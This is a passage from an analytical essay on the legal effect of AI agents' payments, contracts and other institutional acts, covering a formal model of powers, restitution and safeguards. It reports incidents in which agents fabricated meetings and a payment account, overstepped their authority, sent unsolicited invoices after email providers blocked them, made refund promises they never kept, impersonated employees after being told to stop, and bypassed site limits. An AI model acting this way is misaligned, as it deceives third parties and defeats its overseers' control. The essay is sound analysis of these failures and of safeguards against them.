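The agent has an illegitimate ability for eight hours and uses it once. If the technician had disabled the key at 8:00, and nobody could have issued another, the agent would instead have had an ungrounded power until Lewis withdrew it at 9:00. The firm's duty to pay its suppliers would not have been ungrounded, because Lewis could still pay by bank transfer.

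The result depends on who the model lists as the payer. The table treats the AI agent as a party with its own power. If software is only a tool, the payer is the firm, which has the power to spend its own money all day, so the model shows no fault. A designer who wants to catch revoked agents therefore has to list each agent separately, even if the law would not treat it as a party.

It also matters whose rules the list represents. Withdrawing the authority changes the relationship between the firm and its agent, but the bank has not been told, and its agreement with the firm may entitle it to act on any order that carries a working key. A supplier that the agent has paid for months may also still be entitled to treat the agent as authorized. Marino and colleagues assume a single list of powers and duties that applies to everyone. To represent this Friday correctly, they would need one list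 for the firm and its agent and another for the firm and its bank, and the two lists would differ between 9:00 and 17:00.

### Why a new rule cannot remove an ability

Marino and colleagues prove that, in their model, Lewis cannot solve the problem with any stricter policy, such as adding "An agent without authority must never pay" to the firm's rules.

Any sequence of actions that was possible under the old rules, such as Lewis withdrawing the authority and the agent then paying, is still possible under any other rules if the parties start from the same tokens. The first action requires only its tokens and a party capable of it. The new rules affect neither, so the action is still possible and moves the tokens exactly as before. Each later action therefore also starts from the same tokens as under the old rules, and the same reasoning applies to it. The parties' powers and duties may differ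 at every step, but no action depends on them. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the new rules can't make anything possible that was impossible before, so the parties' abilities are the same under every set of rules.

An illegitimate ability can therefore be repaired by removing it from the operational layer or by changing the rules to authorize it. An ungrounded power or duty can be repaired by removing it from the rules or by changing the operational layer so that the agent can exercise the power or perform the duty.

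| Fault | Repair by taking away | Repair by adding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay without authority | Disable the key | Authorise the agent again |
| The agent has authority but no working key | Withdraw the authority | Issue a new key |

Marino and colleagues allow only repairs that take something away, unless there is an independent reason to add more. Otherwise a firm could make any unauthorised payment system pass the test by authorising everything it can do. But a system in which nobody can do anything has no faults, so they also require that a repaired system can still reach the outcomes its designer wants. In the consignment example, the broker must still be able to sell, the owner to terminate and the creditor to seize.

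They repair that example by changing both layers. Selling, termination and bankruptcy each now use up the mandate token, so the broker can't sell after a bankruptcy. Each also ends the broker's duty to sell and all the powers the parties had at the start. Bankruptcy still gives the creditor the power to seize.

The proof holds even though changing a rule often removes an ability. For example, if the bank's software checks a list of authorised agents before every payment, deleting the agent from the list stops it from paying. But the list is part of the operational layer, because it works like a token that each payment needs, so deleting the agent's entry is an operational change. In practice, the two layers should be connected, so that the click with which Lewis withdraws the authority also disables the key. A credential that expires every hour would be a weaker safeguard, because the agent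 could keep making payments for up to an hour after she stopped renewing it.

However, the theorem's usefulness depends on how complete the diagram is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marino and colleagues use this incident to illustrate how agents may combine tools they are permitted to use and get further than their designers intended. A designer who had not thought of such a combination would leave it out of the diagram, and the model can't find an illegitimate ability that the diagram omits.

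The model also doesn't settle whether an act without power takes effect. If the bankrupt broker sells the Lego to a passing customer, the model classes the broker's ability to sell as illegitimate but doesn't determine who then owns the Lego. In English law, a buyer usually gets no better title than the seller had, but exceptions protect some innocent buyers. A duty counts as grounded if somebody could discharge it, even if only with great luck. Marino and colleagues made their repair by hand and leave finding repairs automatically to future work.

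### When the money has already gone

Suppose the invoice the agent paid at noon was forged, and the agent paid it in cryptocurrency. The firm's lawyers may conclude that the agent had no authority, but that doesn't bring back the £4,000. The computers that maintain a public blockchain check whether a transfer has a valid signature and whether the sender has enough money, but they can't check whether Lewis withdrew the agent's authority that morning. Once they have confirmed the transfer, usually no bank can recall it, and only someone with the recipient's key can send the money back.

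The main legal remedy is restitution, which requires a person to give back what they received without a good legal reason. Restitution leaves the original transfer in place and obliges the recipient to make another in the opposite direction. The firm therefore has to identify the recipient, who must still have something to pay with. The blockchain shows the address that received the money but not its owner's name. If the forger later moves the money to an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court can order the exchange to freeze the account and disclose the name. Otherwise, the firm may win in court but recover nothing.

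The software can't repay the firm either. Hoppe (2026) points out in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that "agentic wallets", which let AI agents make payments by themselves, bear no liability for fraudulent payments. Any claim against the wallet's supplier would be for damages, not restitution, because the supplier never had the £4,000.

Restitution can be slow even when the recipient is honest and wealthy and everyone knows where the money is. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, about $8 million in interest, but mistakenly sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Several lenders refused to return about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed them that much anyway, although the loan was not yet due. They won at trial in 2021, and an appeal court did not reverse the decision until September 2022.

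A recipient may also have a defence. If the agent had paid £4,000 to a small charity by mistake, and the charity had spent £1,000 of it in good faith on a party it would not otherwise have held, an English court would probably not make the charity repay that £1,000. Restitution also usually requires both sides to return what they received. If the firm's contract for the chairs turns out to be void, the firm can recover its £30,000 and the supplier its chairs. If guests have broken fifty of them by then, the firm will probably have to pay for those.

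Some results of a void act cannot be undone. If the agent sent a rival the floor plans of a new hall, the rival would still know the plans after deleting the file. If it sold the firm's only van without authority on the morning of a wedding, getting the van back on Monday would be too late for the wedding. Money can compensate for such losses, but restitution can't, because nothing the recipient could return would put things right.

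Financial exchanges deal with mistaken trades by reserving the right to cancel them. On 6 May 2010 many American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading, and some shares changed hands for a penny. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash. This was fast and did not require anyone to prove the intent behind an automated trade. It was also arbitrary, because an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. An exchange also needs the legal right to cancel a trade, as well as the technical ability. Quoine, the exchange in Singapore, was able to reverse B2C2's trades in its own accounts, but its contract with its customers did not allow it to do so.

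Stopping a transfer is easier than reversing one. When investors agree to trade shares in the United States, the shares and the money normally change hands one business day later. Until then, the parties have a contract, but neither has handed anything over. A firm can copy this by delaying its AI agent's larger payments by a day. The agent's noon payment would then still be in the queue when the technician disabled the key at 17:00. But disabling the key prevents only new orders. Unless the software checks the agent's authority again before releasing the money, the £4,000 will still leave on Saturday.

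In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about 3.6 million ether. The fund's code imposed a waiting period of several weeks before the attacker could withdraw the ether, which gave most of Ethereum's users time to adopt new software that moved it to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority thought the code's result should stand and kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. So a blockchain transfer is irreversible only as long as the people who maintain the blockchain don't change it, and they are very unlikely to do that for a conference firm that has lost £4,000.

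Delaying payments has drawbacks even when nothing is wrong, because suppliers wait longer for their money and the firm may miss a bargain. A delay is also useless unless a person or other software checks the queue. A firm might therefore delay only payments to new recipients or payments it couldn't recover.

### A shopkeeper that could not tell what had happened

These safeguards would matter less if AI agents reliably identified which institutional acts they had performed and which were lawful. Companies have published several accounts of agents that did not. Most are anecdotes, so they can show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

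In the best-known experiment, *Project Vend*, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers in the company's chat system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

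On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed this out, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons in the cartoon, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The next day its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

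Wrongly believing that someone has signed a contract is more serious than most factual mistakes, because other acts depend on it. If the firm's AI agent wrongly recorded that a supplier had signed a two-year contract, the firm might stop looking for other suppliers and let their offers lapse. The invented payment account could have caused a more direct loss. A customer who sent money to it would have paid a stranger or nobody, and might then have argued that the debt was settled because the shop's own agent had given the payment instructions.

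The set-up was partly responsible for the episode. Claudius's instructions read, "You are the owner of a vending machine," although software can't own one. They also described the chat system it used as email. Anthropic acknowledges that parts of the arrangement were somewhat deceptive but doesn't know what set off the episode. A person given false information about their own legal position might also have made mistakes, but probably wouldn't have claimed, as Claudius did, to have visited the Simpsons, a fictional family.

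For a second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. It also gave Claudius better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. According to Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), the shop had mostly stopped losing money, but the AI agents running it still misunderstood their own powers.

In one case, an engineer asked to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Cash worked out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, the shop would pay the difference if the price had gone up, and the engineer would pay it if the price had gone down. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. If nobody had spoken up and the price had risen to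 $0.85, the shop would have paid $80 under an unlawful contract. Few human shopkeepers know about this law, but one might still have questioned whether a snack shop should bet on onion prices.

After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius also tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius answered that the CEO would have to approve the hire anyway. But the CEO was Cash, another AI agent, whose approval would have had no legal effect unless someone at Anthropic or Andon Labs had given it authority to hire.

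Claudius also mishandled a staff vote on a name for the CEO agent. One of the staff, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". Another claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for that name, and then proposed "Big Mihir" instead. Claudius accepted the votes and announced that Mihir had become the actual CEO. It had counted votes that it had no reason to believe anyone had cast, and it had treated a vote on a name as an election to an office. The election was void, but the people running the experiment still had to step in to put Cash in charge.

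Adding a manager agent, Cash, did not provide much of a check. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Anthropic had more success making Claudius follow procedures, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also gave Claudius no access to the payment system, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. This operational safeguard would have worked even if Claudius had been certain of its authority.

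Anthropic's employees were trying to trick the shop, and so were journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* when Anthropic put a machine in their newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. These gifts may have been legally valid, because a deployer who puts an agent in charge of a shop and invites customers to bargain with it gives it considerable apparent authority. However, a customer who knows they are tricking the agent is in a weaker legal position than one who gets lucky.

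### Four markets, one of them real

*Project Deal* (2026), a later experiment by Anthropic, gives a clear example of identical acts with different effects. In short interviews, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Each then got an AI agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without checking with the people they represented.

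Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. The employees would exchange goods in only one of them, and they did not learn which until they had filled in a survey about the results. The agents completed 782 deals across all four markets. The 186 deals in the real market were worth just over $4,000, and the other 596 did not change who owned anything.

An agent's "It's a deal" was the same act in every Project Deal market, but whether it counted depended on a decision the organisers had made beforehand and kept secret. In Searle's terms, X was the same and only C differed, and no trader could have found out C by examining X. An AI agent that can't tell a live website from a training copy faces the same problem with higher stakes. It may buy chairs by accident because it thinks the live site is a copy, or leave its firm without chairs because it thinks a copy is the live site.

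In the real market, people brought in their belongings and handed them over. One employee had bought the same model of snowboard he already owned. The deal took full effect and he received the snowboard, but he didn't need it. Another employee, Mikaela, had told her agent to buy something for itself for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller brought them in, and Anthropic now keeps them in its office "on behalf of Claude". This worked as a purchase by Mikaela but not as a gift to Claude, because Claude can't own ping-pong balls.

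UETA has attributed contracts made by software to its users for more than twenty-five years, so Anthropic goes too far in concluding that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". A court would have had little trouble with the sale of the ping-pong balls, though Anthropic had removed most of the difficulties in advance. Every participant had agreed to honour the deals their agent made, the sums were small, and the buyer and seller worked for the same company. If they had been strangers, somebody would have disputed the sale of the snowboard.

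In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to exchange books for them. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent ranked the available books in the same order as its owner on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about what people wanted. This failure differs from Claudius's because an agent can recognize that it has made a deal and still make one its owner doesn't want.

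### Invoices, permits and forms

AI agents have also affected people who were outside the company that deployed them and had not agreed to take part in any experiment. In the summer of 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Its report *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) states that the models earned nothing from customers and sent 2,797 emails.

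One agent, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, had been offering people free reports on their software to try to sell them a longer one. When email providers blocked its messages, it switched to the payment company Stripe, which would email an invoice to anyone. It sent 50 strangers invoices for between $49 and $599 each, $12,350 in total, for work nobody had ordered or done. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, used the same method to send $81 in invoices. When people began to complain, Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents and cancelled every invoice.

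The Qwen agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". It seems to have thought of invoices mainly as emails that nobody would block. But an invoice is a request to pay a debt, and sending one doesn't create the debt, so the 50 strangers owed nothing. If a busy accounts department had paid the $49 without checking, the agent would have brought in money without making a sale, and the department would have been entitled to a refund.

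Daily Sabah reports that in a vending simulation run by Andon Labs, an AI agent told customers it would refund them and never did. If the shop had been real, the agent's words might well have created a legal duty to pay, even though no refunds followed.

Andon Labs has since let AI agents run real businesses. At its shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, though their formal employer is Andon Labs (Fortune, 2026). Luna's job offers take effect because Andon Labs has the power to employ people and has accepted the consequences. Nobody had done so for Claudius's job offer to the security guard.

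PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, took in 44,000 Swedish kronor in its first two weeks. Mona also got a permit for outdoor seating from the police. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs' own account, notes that the police website did not require BankID, the electronic identification that many Swedish services use. The police sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen, but granted the permit after Mona corrected the application.

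Mona's emails to the alcohol licensing office were less innocent, because it wrote them in the name of an Andon Labs employee, expecting officials to answer a human more quickly. After its employers told it to stop, it did the same thing in a different colleague's name. An official who relied on such an email would have attributed the request to a person who knew nothing about it. Mona was no longer allowed to do this, but it could still type any name at the end of an email. If the licensing office had required BankID, the instruction to stop would hardly have been necessary.

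Rules of conduct may protect even less when an agent can't tell what kind of act it is performing. Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Coke*, tested how readily AI agents complete transactions in a web browser when the page conceals that the deal is illicit. They also found that agents whose simulated businesses were losing money could turn to different, often harmful, tools to recover their losses.

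In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic said that this and the other incidents in the report had minimal real-world impact. Some of them involved websites of American government agencies, where a form can be an application or a sworn statement, so a form submitted by mistake on another page might have been harder to withdraw.

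Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Marino and colleagues' theorem supports this fix, because a model without access to a website can't submit a form there, whether or not it treats the submission as authorized. Andon Labs couldn't do the same with the agent running its Stockholm café, which has to write to suppliers and officials. Willison thinks a person should be involved whenever such an agent does something that affects outsiders. In a Petri net, each outgoing email would use up one token representing that person's approval.
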